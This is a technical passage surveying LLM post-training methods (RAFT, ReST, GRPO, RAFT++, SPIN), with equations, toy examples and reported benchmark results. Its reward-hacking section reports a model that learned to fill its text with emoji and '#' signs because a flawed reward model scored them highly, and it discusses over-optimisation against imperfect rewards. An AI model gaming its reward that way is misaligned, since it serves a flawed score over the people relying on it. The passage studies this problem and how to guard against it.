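Other groups were working on the same idea, and the method most similar to RAFT is ReST, which *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) tested on machine translation. ReST alternates between a Grow step, in which the model generates many translations, and several Improve steps, in which it trains on those that score above a threshold. The threshold rises with each Improve step, so the model can train several times on one batch of samples, which takes a lot of compute to generate. The original human translations remain in the dataset to keep the model from drifting.

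A threshold selects differently from best-of-$K$. In the toy case, a threshold of 0.5 removes A and leaves B and C in their original proportions, so a model fitted exactly to the remaining samples alone would give A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. One round of best-of-2 still gives A a probability of 0.25, because A is selected when the model draws it twice. A threshold can also leave a hard prompt with no training examples, whereas RAFT always keeps one response, even if all $K$ are poor. Unlike RAFT's selection, a threshold depends on the scale of the reward.

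On a German–English benchmark, supervised training scored 70.9 out of 100. ReST reached 77.8 with one Grow step and 83.1 with two, while PPO scored 71.6 with about as much data as one Grow step. These scores again come from the reward model that did the filtering. A later variant, *Beyond Human Data* (2023), replaced the learned reward with right-or-wrong feedback on mathematics and code. Others have since tested RAFT in that setting too.

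Industry calls this family of methods *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used it to fine-tune Llama 2 on best-of-K outputs. For Llama 3, Meta combined rejection sampling with DPO.

### Reward hacking

Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT helps against reward hacking because developers can inspect the winners before the model trains on them. Gulcehre and colleagues make the same point about ReST. In an early version of RAFT's LLaMA experiment, the reward model mistakenly favoured responses with emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon began using both throughout its text. The researchers noticed because the diversity of the winners dropped quickly. They then cleaned or deleted the affected responses before training.

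A person who inspects the winners can catch a rare flaw early, before selection quickly makes it common. Suppose the toy case has a fourth response, D, which the model writes once in a thousand attempts. D is terrible, but the reward model wrongly gives it the highest score. With $K = 32$, D makes up about 3% of the winners in the first round, or some 65 of 2,048, so a person who reads 100 winners would see about three D responses. If nobody removes the D responses and the model fits the winners exactly, D makes up 64% of the winners in the second round.

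Inspection helps only if the reader recognises the flaw. An invented statistic in a fluent answer is much harder to spot than emoji in random places, and the reward model may have learned to score such answers highly from labellers who overlooked the same fault. Inspection is therefore useful against crude reward hacking, but I would not expect it to catch many errors that people find convincing.

 

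The paper's tests show that RAFT over-optimises. Dong and colleagues trained two weaker reward models, with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and treated the usual 3-billion-parameter model's score as the true reward. As RAFT and PPO optimised a weak model, the true reward first rose and then fell. With the weakest model, RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO and then declined sharply. The true reward tended to fall once the weak model's score had levelled off, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

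RAFT held up better than PPO when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, partly because an error that shifts all responses to a prompt equally cannot change their ranking. When noise does change which response wins, the winner is usually still decent. But reward hacking comes from systematic errors, which favour the same kind of response every time, and averaging over many prompts does not remove them.

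Research on best-of-K sampling finds the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it for best-of-K and reinforcement learning, and found that the curves change smoothly with the size of the reward model, which makes the peak predictable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward must eventually lower the true reward, and proposes tuning the amount of selection to stop before that point.

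Theorists disagree about how serious this defect is. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) discusses an earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues, which found best-of-K suboptimal in terms of average true reward. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by win rate, and judge the reward model by how often it orders pairs correctly. On those terms, best-of-K is optimal for a well-chosen $K$. It still leads to reward hacking when $K$ is too large, so they propose a variant that penalizes responses that are improbable under the original model. The variant's performance provably does not decay as $K$ grows. These results all concern sampling from a fixed model, so they apply to RAFT only to the extent that fine-tuning reproduces the winners.

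How much selection can a reward model support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the answer to the number of comparisons $M$ behind it. In their model the true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and a policy with a KL divergence of at most $D$ can gain no more than

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{D,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

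where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $D$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

For the 112,000 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, the logarithm is at most 12.3. Exact fitting with $K = 32$ would reach that limit in about four rounds, or fewer if $p$ is small. Actual RAFT rounds move the model much less, so this estimate is not a stopping rule, but it shows why a larger $K$ or more rounds cannot substitute for more preference data.

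## Is anything lost by discarding the lower-ranked responses?

RAFT trains only on the highest-ranked responses, so a rejected response becomes less likely only because others become more likely. If a model fails a mathematics problem seven times out of eight, RAFT wastes the information in those seven failures about which mistakes the model tends to make. But a solution can go wrong in many ways, and making one wrong solution less likely does not favour a right solution over another wrong one.

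The toy model shows the difference. Suppose that training adjusts one score for each of the responses A, B and C, and that the probabilities are the exponentials of these scores, rescaled to sum to 1. A gradient step of size 1 can either raise the log-probability of C, the best response, or lower that of A, the worst:

| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 |
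| After pushing C up | 0.312 | 0.229 | 0.459 | 1.15 |
| After pushing A down | 0.318 | 0.425 | 0.256 | 0.94 |

Pushing A down and pushing C up take about the same amount of probability from A. When we push A down, more than two thirds of that amount goes to B, because B was already likelier than C. Pushing C up also takes probability from B, even though B is better than A. Training on winners alone can therefore make acceptable responses less likely if they seldom win.

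Negative examples are harder to use when responses are long. A wrong proof may contain forty correct steps and one error, and a method that scores only the final answer makes all forty-one steps less likely.

### How GRPO uses the whole group

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) draws $K$ responses to a prompt, as RAFT does, but trains on all of them. Response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

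where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the toy model writes A, B and C once each, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. (In a group of two, the numerator is half the difference between the two rewards, which links GRPO to P3O.) Every token of a response shares its advantage, which enters PPO's clipped objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

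Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. GRPO needs no critic because it uses the group average as the baseline. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, and many developers then adopted the method for mathematics and code, where a program can often check whether an answer is right. Researchers call a reward based on such a check a *verifiable reward*.

When rewards are simply right or wrong and a share $p$ of the group is right, each right answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If one answer in four is right, it gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training strongly reinforces a rare right answer. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on training.

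### RAFT against GRPO on mathematics

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the rejected responses matter in practice by comparing RAFT with GRPO and several other methods. Some of the researchers had also worked on the original RAFT paper.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, a general model with 3 billion. The training set, Numina-Math, contains about 860,000 problems with known answers, from Chinese school exercises to olympiad questions. A program gave each response a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. In each iteration, the model generated four responses to each of 1,024 problems. Because several responses to a problem often tie for the highest reward, this version of RAFT keeps all the correct ones and skips the problem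 if all four are wrong.

The scores below are average accuracies, in per cent, on three benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench), with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Method | Qwen, 7B | LLaMA, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
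| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT takes several gradient steps on each batch of winners, so the samples become outdated as the model changes, as in PPO. *RAFT++* therefore adds PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$ and its clipping. For each token of a winning response, it maximises $\min(\rho_t,\, 1+\epsilon)$, which is PPO's objective with an advantage of 1 for winners and 0 for all other responses.

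The clipping was essential, since a variant with the ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT. Without clipping, the gradient for a token is proportional to $\rho_t$, so a token that has already gained probability gets a larger update.

GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on LLaMA. Xiong and colleagues report a single score for each method, without the spread over repeated runs, so gaps this small could be due to chance. RAFT++, which ignores every wrong answer, still came close to GRPO, which uses them all, and it beat PPO on both models.

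Iterative DPO also learns from wrong answers, which it uses as the rejected responses in its pairs, yet it scored below plain RAFT. Most of the gap came from Minerva Math, where it scored 31.2 against RAFT's 40.8. It was slightly ahead on Olympiad Bench, with 39.3 against 38.6. The DPO results come from only one model and from different code than the other methods used, so they are weak evidence against DPO.

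### Groups with no right answer

In this experiment, Reinforce is the policy gradient with clipping but without a baseline. It raises the probability of right answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones with equal weight. When all four answers to a problem are wrong, it lowers the probability of all four, and much of the lost probability may go to other wrong answers.

Groups in which every response is wrong, or every response is right, are common. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time gets all four attempts wrong in 66% of cases. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) reports that all-wrong groups are frequent early in training and that all-right groups become more common as the model improves.

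To find out what makes GRPO better than Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues changed Reinforce one piece at a time on the LLaMA model and tracked the training reward. Removing groups in which every response was wrong gave the largest gain, while removing only the all-right groups helped little. Removing both, a version they named *Reinforce-Rej*, gave a slightly higher reward than removing the all-wrong groups alone and kept responses more varied. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation then added almost nothing. They concluded that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from ignoring all-wrong groups, not from how it normalises rewards.

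One of the paper's own variants is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that ignoring all-wrong groups is enough. This variant only subtracts the group's average reward, which also cancels an all-wrong group, since −1 minus −1 is 0. But it raised the KL divergence without improving the reward. The weights of right and wrong answers within mixed groups probably matter too.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether better prompt selection could make up for the missing negatives, using Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting problem with one integer answer. One arm used GRPO. The other sampled answers once from the initial model and fine-tuned on the correct ones. The fine-tuning arm had 27 trial runs to tune its settings, and GRPO had none. GRPO still won by 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on a mixture of difficulties.

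Chaudhry then restricted both methods to the 73 prompts that the initial model solved sometimes but not always. This gave fine-tuning the same kind of filter that GRPO applies automatically. The filter did not help fine-tuning, and GRPO led by 10.9 points. Three rounds of fresh sampling, which bring fine-tuning closer to RAFT, recovered 3.2 of those points. The remaining gap cannot be attributed to the value of wrong answers alone, because GRPO drew fresh samples at each of its 300 steps. RAFT++ also resamples often, which may be why it came much closer to GRPO in the earlier experiment.

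### How training on winners narrows the model

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations. Then it slowed down and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \pi(y|x)$$

The entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same response. In the toy case, it starts at 1.03 and falls to 0.47 after three exact rounds of best-of-2. When entropy is low, the responses RAFT samples are often the same, so it has little to choose from.

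On both models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. The researchers then raised the LLaMA model's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so that a token could gain more probability from each batch. This kept the entropy steadier and improved the later stages of training, which supports their explanation.

A broader study, *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the Qwen result may overstate how well RAFT works. The study compared training on right answers only, wrong answers only, and both, using three models. Right answers alone reduced entropy quickly and made responses shorter, while wrong answers alone preserved entropy and made responses longer. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, either kind alone raised the reward, though less than both together. On a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, either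 kind alone made the model worse.

When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained only on right answers, it began to guess answers without working them out, and its reward dropped sharply before recovering. Training it only on wrong answers produced no steady progress and eventually led to garbled text, because probability kept moving from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, giving wrong answers twice the weight of right ones produced the best validation results.

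Lower entropy would be harmless if the model lost only wrong solutions. With right-or-wrong rewards, a model that fitted RAFT's winners exactly would keep all right solutions in their original proportions, but training takes small gradient steps instead. In a model with one score per response, each right solution's score initially rises in proportion to its current probability, so common solutions become more likely relative to rare ones, and the next batch contains still more of them.

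Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, analyse this effect in a simplified model, where a solution is a path through a graph of reasoning steps. A rare solution contains at least one step that the initial model seldom takes. They prove that RAFT, Reinforce, PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty can all drive the probability of every rare valid solution towards zero. The model then fails on problems that only a rare solution can solve. Their simulation gave these shares of the output, in per cent:

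| Method | Common valid solutions | Rare valid solutions | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.7 | 8.1 | 70.3 |
| RAFT | 95.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Reinforce | 94.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| PPO | 91.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Training that rejects already likely solutions | 49.6 | 17.4 | 33.0 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5 | 16.3 | 37.3 |

RAFT lost the largest share of rare solutions, but PPO also lost a third of them, even though it uses negative advantages. Discarding lower-ranked responses therefore makes the problem worse but is not its only cause. The last two methods preserved rare solutions, but about a third of their output was still invalid.

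Bu and colleagues' analysis may exaggerate how much RAFT loses. They differentiate through RAFT's sampling, which makes a correct step less likely whenever its probability is below about 37%. Ordinary RAFT treats the samples as fixed data, so its first update on a batch matches that of Reinforce with rewards of 1 and 0. Bu and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply directly to large models. In Chaudhry's experiment, the initial model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved about 96%, a difference too small to show that anything was lost.

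### Giving hard prompts more samples

Drawing the same number of samples for every prompt also favours problems the model already solves well. With eight samples per prompt, the model produces on average about seven right answers to a problem it solves 90% of the time, but fewer than one to a problem it solves 10% of the time. In Chaudhry's mixed set, hard problems made up a third of the prompts but only 595 of the 7,961 answers the filter kept.

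*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proposes GVM-RAFT, which divides the sampling budget unequally among prompts. Let $p_i$ be the success rate on prompt $i$, $n_i$ its number of samples, and $G_i$ the typical size of the gradient from its correct answers. The noise in the training gradient is at most $\sum_i G_i^2/(p_i n_i)$. For a fixed total number of samples, this bound is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$.

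This rule would spend most of the budget on problems that the model cannot solve at all, or whose answer key is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore add a correction. With their settings, the allocation is

$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + 0.001/p_i}}$$

If gradient sizes are equal, a prompt with a 10% success rate gets almost three times as many samples as one with 90%. The allocation peaks at a success rate of about 3%. A prompt that the model solves once in a thousand attempts gets slightly fewer samples than the 90% prompt. The method estimates $p_i$ and $G_i$ from a preliminary round of samples and updates these estimates about every ten training steps.

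On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised RAFT++'s average over five mathematics benchmarks from 36.42 to 39.64, above ordinary GRPO's 38.11. The same allocation raised GRPO to 40.42. On the 7-billion-parameter version, RAFT++'s average barely changed, from 49.06 to 49.13. Yao and colleagues also report that the smaller model converged two to four times faster, measured in update steps. That measure leaves out the time needed to generate the preliminary samples, so the saving in computation is probably smaller.

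### Learning from winners across different tasks

GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point. This is easy for a mathematics problem but impractical for an agent that acts on a live computer system, because its first attempt may change the system. *Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) avoids this requirement by storing past attempts in a buffer. It repeatedly draws $m$ of them at random and trains on the best $k$. RAFT corresponds to the case where all $m$ attempts answer the current prompt and $k = 1$.

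De Vries and colleagues tested this on Search-R1, a benchmark of more than 50,000 questions that a model answers with the help of a search tool. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training on the best of every four attempts gave 35.46% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points over three runs. The published scores were 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. They took these scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods, and claim only to match them.

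On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on the best one or two of five attempts worked about as well as GRPO and PPO. When the best three were kept, performance collapsed after the success rate peaked at around 40%. If fewer than three of the five attempts succeeded, failed attempts filled the remaining places and the model learned to imitate them. This happened more often as the model got worse.

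A response can also rank highly through luck rather than quality. In one simulation, the best option had an average reward of 10, while a distractor's rewards averaged 0 but varied widely. With enough variation, both Follow the Winners and DPO drifted towards choosing at random, while GRPO kept choosing the best option if its learning rate was low enough. When rewards were occasionally enormous, GRPO did worse because it uses their actual size, while the two ranking methods stayed stable.

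### From checkable answers to preference rewards

The loss of entropy probably also occurs with preference rewards, since it comes from repeatedly training a model on its own highest-ranked responses. It is much less certain that RAFT++ would nearly match GRPO with preference rewards, because all the language-model experiments above used tasks with checkable answers, and most used Qwen models. The original RAFT experiment did use preference rewards, but it compared RAFT only with PPO, and the comparison was uneven.

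These methods also behave differently when a reward model supplies the scores. Exact ties are rare, so GRPO almost never skips a group, even if all its responses are terrible. It also magnifies trivial differences. Rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 produce the same advantages as 0, 1 and 2, although gaps of 0.01 may be noise. RAFT has a similar problem because it always keeps the top-scoring response, whereas in the mathematics experiments it could skip a problem if no response was correct. Follow the Winners would also face the difficulty of comparing scores across prompts.

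A response that comes second in a preference ranking may be excellent, unlike a wrong answer to an equation, which is wrong whatever the other answers are. Training the model to make an excellent response less likely could do harm, and discarding it loses a good example.

The loss depends largely on whether high or low scores are more trustworthy. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, study checks that can prove an answer wrong but not right. For example, a program that fails a test is faulty, but a faulty program can also pass by exploiting a gap in the tests. They do the opposite of RAFT and train only on the failures, with weaker updates when few answers in the group pass. They report that this improves the chance of finding a right answer within several attempts on code, logic and mathematics. Reward models may call for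 similar caution, since reward hacking also produces undeserved high scores.

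## How does SPIN train on preferences that nobody has labelled?

RAFT, GRPO and P3O all need something to score the model's responses, such as a reward model or a program that checks answers. SPIN needs only an SFT dataset, in which each prompt comes with one response. Chen and colleagues observed that a model's own responses are worse than the dataset's even after SFT on that dataset. SPIN pairs the two responses to each prompt and trains the model to prefer the dataset's.

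### One round of SPIN

At the start of each round, the current model answers every prompt in the dataset once, and its answers become the rejected responses. It then trains on the resulting pairs, with a frozen copy from the start of the round as the reference model. In the next round, the newly trained model writes the rejected responses and becomes the reference model.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how commuters travel in Southampton. After SFT, the model answered that 55% used cars, 23% used public transport, 12% cycled and 10% walked. It had probably made these figures up. The dataset's response begins with a disclaimer that it has no current data and names buses as historically the most popular choice. After one round of SPIN, the model also began with a disclaimer and described the public transport network without percentages.

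### Deriving the loss from a two-player game

The loss comes from a game between two players. One is a scoring function $f(x,y)$, which should give high scores to the dataset's responses and low scores to the model's. The other is a language model, which should write responses that $f$ scores highly.

Let $\pi_t$ be the model at the start of the round, $y$ the dataset's response and $y'$ a response from $\pi_t$. The scoring function should make the average gap between $f(x,y)$ and $f(x,y')$ as large as possible. But this gap has no upper limit, since doubling every score doubles it. Chen and colleagues therefore pass the gap through a loss $\ell$ that is convex and falls as the gap grows:

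$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

SPIN uses the logistic loss $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, which flattens out once the gap is large, so widening the gap further barely reduces the loss.

The language model's task is to maximise its average score without moving too far from $\pi_t$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot|x)\big)$$

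This is the KL-regularised objective from the derivation of DPO, with $f$ in place of the reward, $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and $\pi_t$ as the reference model. Its solution is therefore proportional to $\pi_t(y|x)\,e^{f(x,y)/\lambda}$.

For an arbitrary $f$, there may be no neural network with exactly this distribution. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only those scoring functions whose solution is a language model $\pi_\theta$ with some setting of the parameters. Solving for $f$ gives

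$$f(x,y) = \lambda\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_t(y|x)\big]$$

apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the gap. Substituting this into the scoring function's loss gives the SPIN loss:

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right]$$

The two players now share parameters, so training the scoring function also produces the next language model. Chen and colleagues took the idea of self-play from programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against themselves. The design resembles generative adversarial networks, but those train two separate networks against each other.

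### What still separates SPIN from DPO

With the logistic loss, the SPIN loss has exactly the form of the DPO loss, because $\log(1+e^{-z}) = -\log\sigma(z)$. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, which describes NVIDIA's software for aligning large models, call the two losses identical. Chen and colleagues nevertheless consider the methods fundamentally different. The differences lie mostly in what surrounds the loss:

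| | DPO | SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Prompts with two responses and a label | Prompts with one response |
| Rejected response | Comes from a fixed dataset | Comes from the current model |
| Rounds | One, in the original form | Several |
| Reference model | The same throughout | Replaced after each round |
| Loss | Logistic, because of Bradley–Terry | Any suitable decreasing convex function |

Because the reference model is updated each round, the loss penalises only the distance from the model at the start of that round. Small changes can add up to a large one over several rounds, and no term in the loss penalises the final model's distance from the original.

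SPIN's theory also allows a hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-z)$, or an exponential loss, $e^{-z}$, but the experiments use the logistic loss, as DPO does. SPIN therefore shares DPO's weakness of controlling only the margin between two responses. *Triplets Better Than Pairs (2026)* reports that in SPIN training the dataset's responses had higher implicit rewards than the model's own responses but lower probabilities.

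### Where exact training would lead

What would the model become if each round minimised the loss exactly? Consider two possible responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt. SPIN produces a pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected with probability $p_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_t(b)$, and the opposite pair with probability $p_{\text{data}}(b)\,\pi_t(a)$. Among the pairs that contain both, the share in which $a$ is the chosen response is

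$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_t(b)}{p_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_t(b) + p_{\text{data}}(b)\,\pi_t(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(a)}{\pi_t(a)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(b)}{\pi_t(b)}\right)$$

This is a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward of a response is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$. The reward is high for responses that are more common in the dataset than in the model's output. Inserting it into the formula for DPO's optimum gives

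$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_t(y|x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Chen and colleagues prove this for the logistic loss, provided that the network can represent the resulting distribution.

Another theorem also covers the other losses. If the model's distribution already equals the dataset's, leaving the model unchanged minimises the loss. If the distributions differ, another model has a lower loss for some value of $\lambda$. The process therefore stops for every value of $\lambda$ only when the two distributions match.

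It stops there because, when the two distributions are equal, every pair is as likely to appear in one order as in the other. A margin of $z$ therefore contributes $\ell(z)$ half of the time and $\ell(-z)$ the other half. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of the two is never below $\ell(0)$, the loss with no margin.

Suppose the dataset in the toy example contains A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, while the model starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the first round, the better response is the chosen one in 63% of the pairs and the worse one in 11%. In the remaining 26%, the two responses are identical, so the pair has no effect. Once the model matches the dataset, the better response is the chosen one in 27% of the pairs and the worse one in another 27%, so their effects cancel out.

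The size of the update depends on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.398 | 0.329 | 0.273 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.345 | 0.398 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.142 | 0.849 | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the model reaches the dataset's distribution in one step. With $\lambda = 2$, it moves only part of the way, and B temporarily becomes too likely, although it started at the right probability. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the model overshoots. Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ in most of their rounds. At that value, an exact update would give C more than 99.99% of the probability. Real training stops far short, because each round uses only one or two pairs per prompt and takes small steps, so the formula predicts the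 direction of an update better than its size.

The average reward rises in the table only because C is both the best response and the one the model most underuses. SPIN's only information about quality comes from the dataset. If A made up 60% of the dataset, SPIN would make A more likely, even though it is the worst response.

SPIN is also closer to SFT than its loss suggests. At the start of a round all pairs have the same weight, and the rejected responses come from the current model. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own responses is zero, so the rejected responses contribute nothing on average, and

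$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SPIN}} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}$$

SPIN and SFT diverge only later in the round, when the rejected responses no longer represent the model being trained and the weights of the pairs begin to differ. With exact training, SFT would also end at the dataset's distribution, so any advantage SPIN has over SFT must come from how real, imperfect training behaves, which only experiments can show.

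### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on about 200,000 conversations from a dataset called UltraChat. They used only the first prompt and response from 50,000 of these conversations, chosen at random. They trained the model for four rounds of SPIN, with two passes over the data in each. From the second round on, they added the previous round's pairs to the new ones, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs. This departs from the theory, because half of the rejected responses came from an older model.

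The paper's main measure was Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six tests: ARC (science questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Winogrande and HellaSwag (common sense), GSM8k (school mathematics) and MMLU (knowledge of many subjects). The paper numbers its rounds from 0, but the table below numbers them from 1.

| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8k | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
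|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
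| One more epoch of SFT | 57.76 | 44.39 | 75.77 | 25.85 | 81.69 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
| DPO | 63.65 | 55.19 | 72.61 | 33.43 | 84.44 | 58.52 | 61.31 |

SPIN raised the average score by 5 points. More than three quarters of the gain came from TruthfulQA and GSM8k, while scores on Winogrande and MMLU fell slightly. The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was approaching its limit. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value from the third round on and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 in the fourth, so the later gains would probably have been small anyway.

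The SPIN paper also reports results on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10. The score rose from 5.94 to 6.46 after one round, 6.65 after two and 6.78 after three. On four smaller reasoning tests, three scores rose by between 1.6 and 3.2 points over three rounds, and the fourth fell from 96.0 to 94.4.

More SFT did not have the same effect. Another epoch (pass over the data) on all 200,000 conversations lowered the average score by almost a point. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves for three epochs, the second and third together added less than one point. SPIN's gain grew as the first round's data increased from 14,000 to 26,000 and then 50,000 pairs. The model had already been trained on the dataset responses that SPIN used, so the gain cannot come simply from training on them again. The model's own responses, or the way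 the loss uses them, must matter.

Chen and colleagues also argue that SPIN needs several rounds. Most of the first round's gain came within two epochs, and training longer on the same pairs never matched the second round. But the second round had fresh responses, a new reference model and twice as many pairs, so it is unclear from this comparison which change made the difference.

SPIN's four rounds took about 36 hours in total on eight A100 GPUs, and generating the responses took less than 6 of those hours. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reports that its SFT and DPO runs on models of the same size typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s. SPIN thus saves the cost of labelling but needs roughly five to nine times as much GPU time as one of these runs.

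### The comparison with Zephyr

The DPO model in the table also started from zephyr-7b-sft-full. It trained on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random one of the others became the rejected one. SPIN was half a point behind this model after one round and 0.8 points ahead after two. By the fourth round it led by almost 2 points, half of which came from GSM8k.

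It is unclear which DPO model this was. The text of the SPIN paper calls it zephyr-7b-beta, the model that Tunstall and colleagues released, but the table in its appendix calls it zephyr-7b-dpo-full. The difference affects the comparison with SPIN. On the four of the six tests that Tunstall and colleagues report, their model averages 66.4, the DPO model in the SPIN paper averages 65.5, and SPIN averages 66.6 after its last round. SPIN's lead therefore almost disappears against the figures in the *Zephyr* paper, although the two papers may have run the tests differently.

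Chen and colleagues then trained the final SPIN model with DPO on the same 62,000 pairs. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 54.90 to 60.07, and the paper reports that its leaderboard average rose to 64.05. The six scores printed beside that average have a mean of 64.74, so at least one of the numbers must be a misprint. The average rose either way, so training on GPT-4's labels still improved the model after four rounds of SPIN.

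### Do leaderboard scores measure preferences?

DPO trains a model towards responses that people prefer, while the leaderboard tests whether a model's answers are correct. On five of the six tests, the model chooses among given answers, so its score does not depend on how well it writes. Tunstall and colleagues note that the leaderboard does not directly measure conversation quality, and they use it mainly to check that training has not damaged a model's reasoning or truthfulness.

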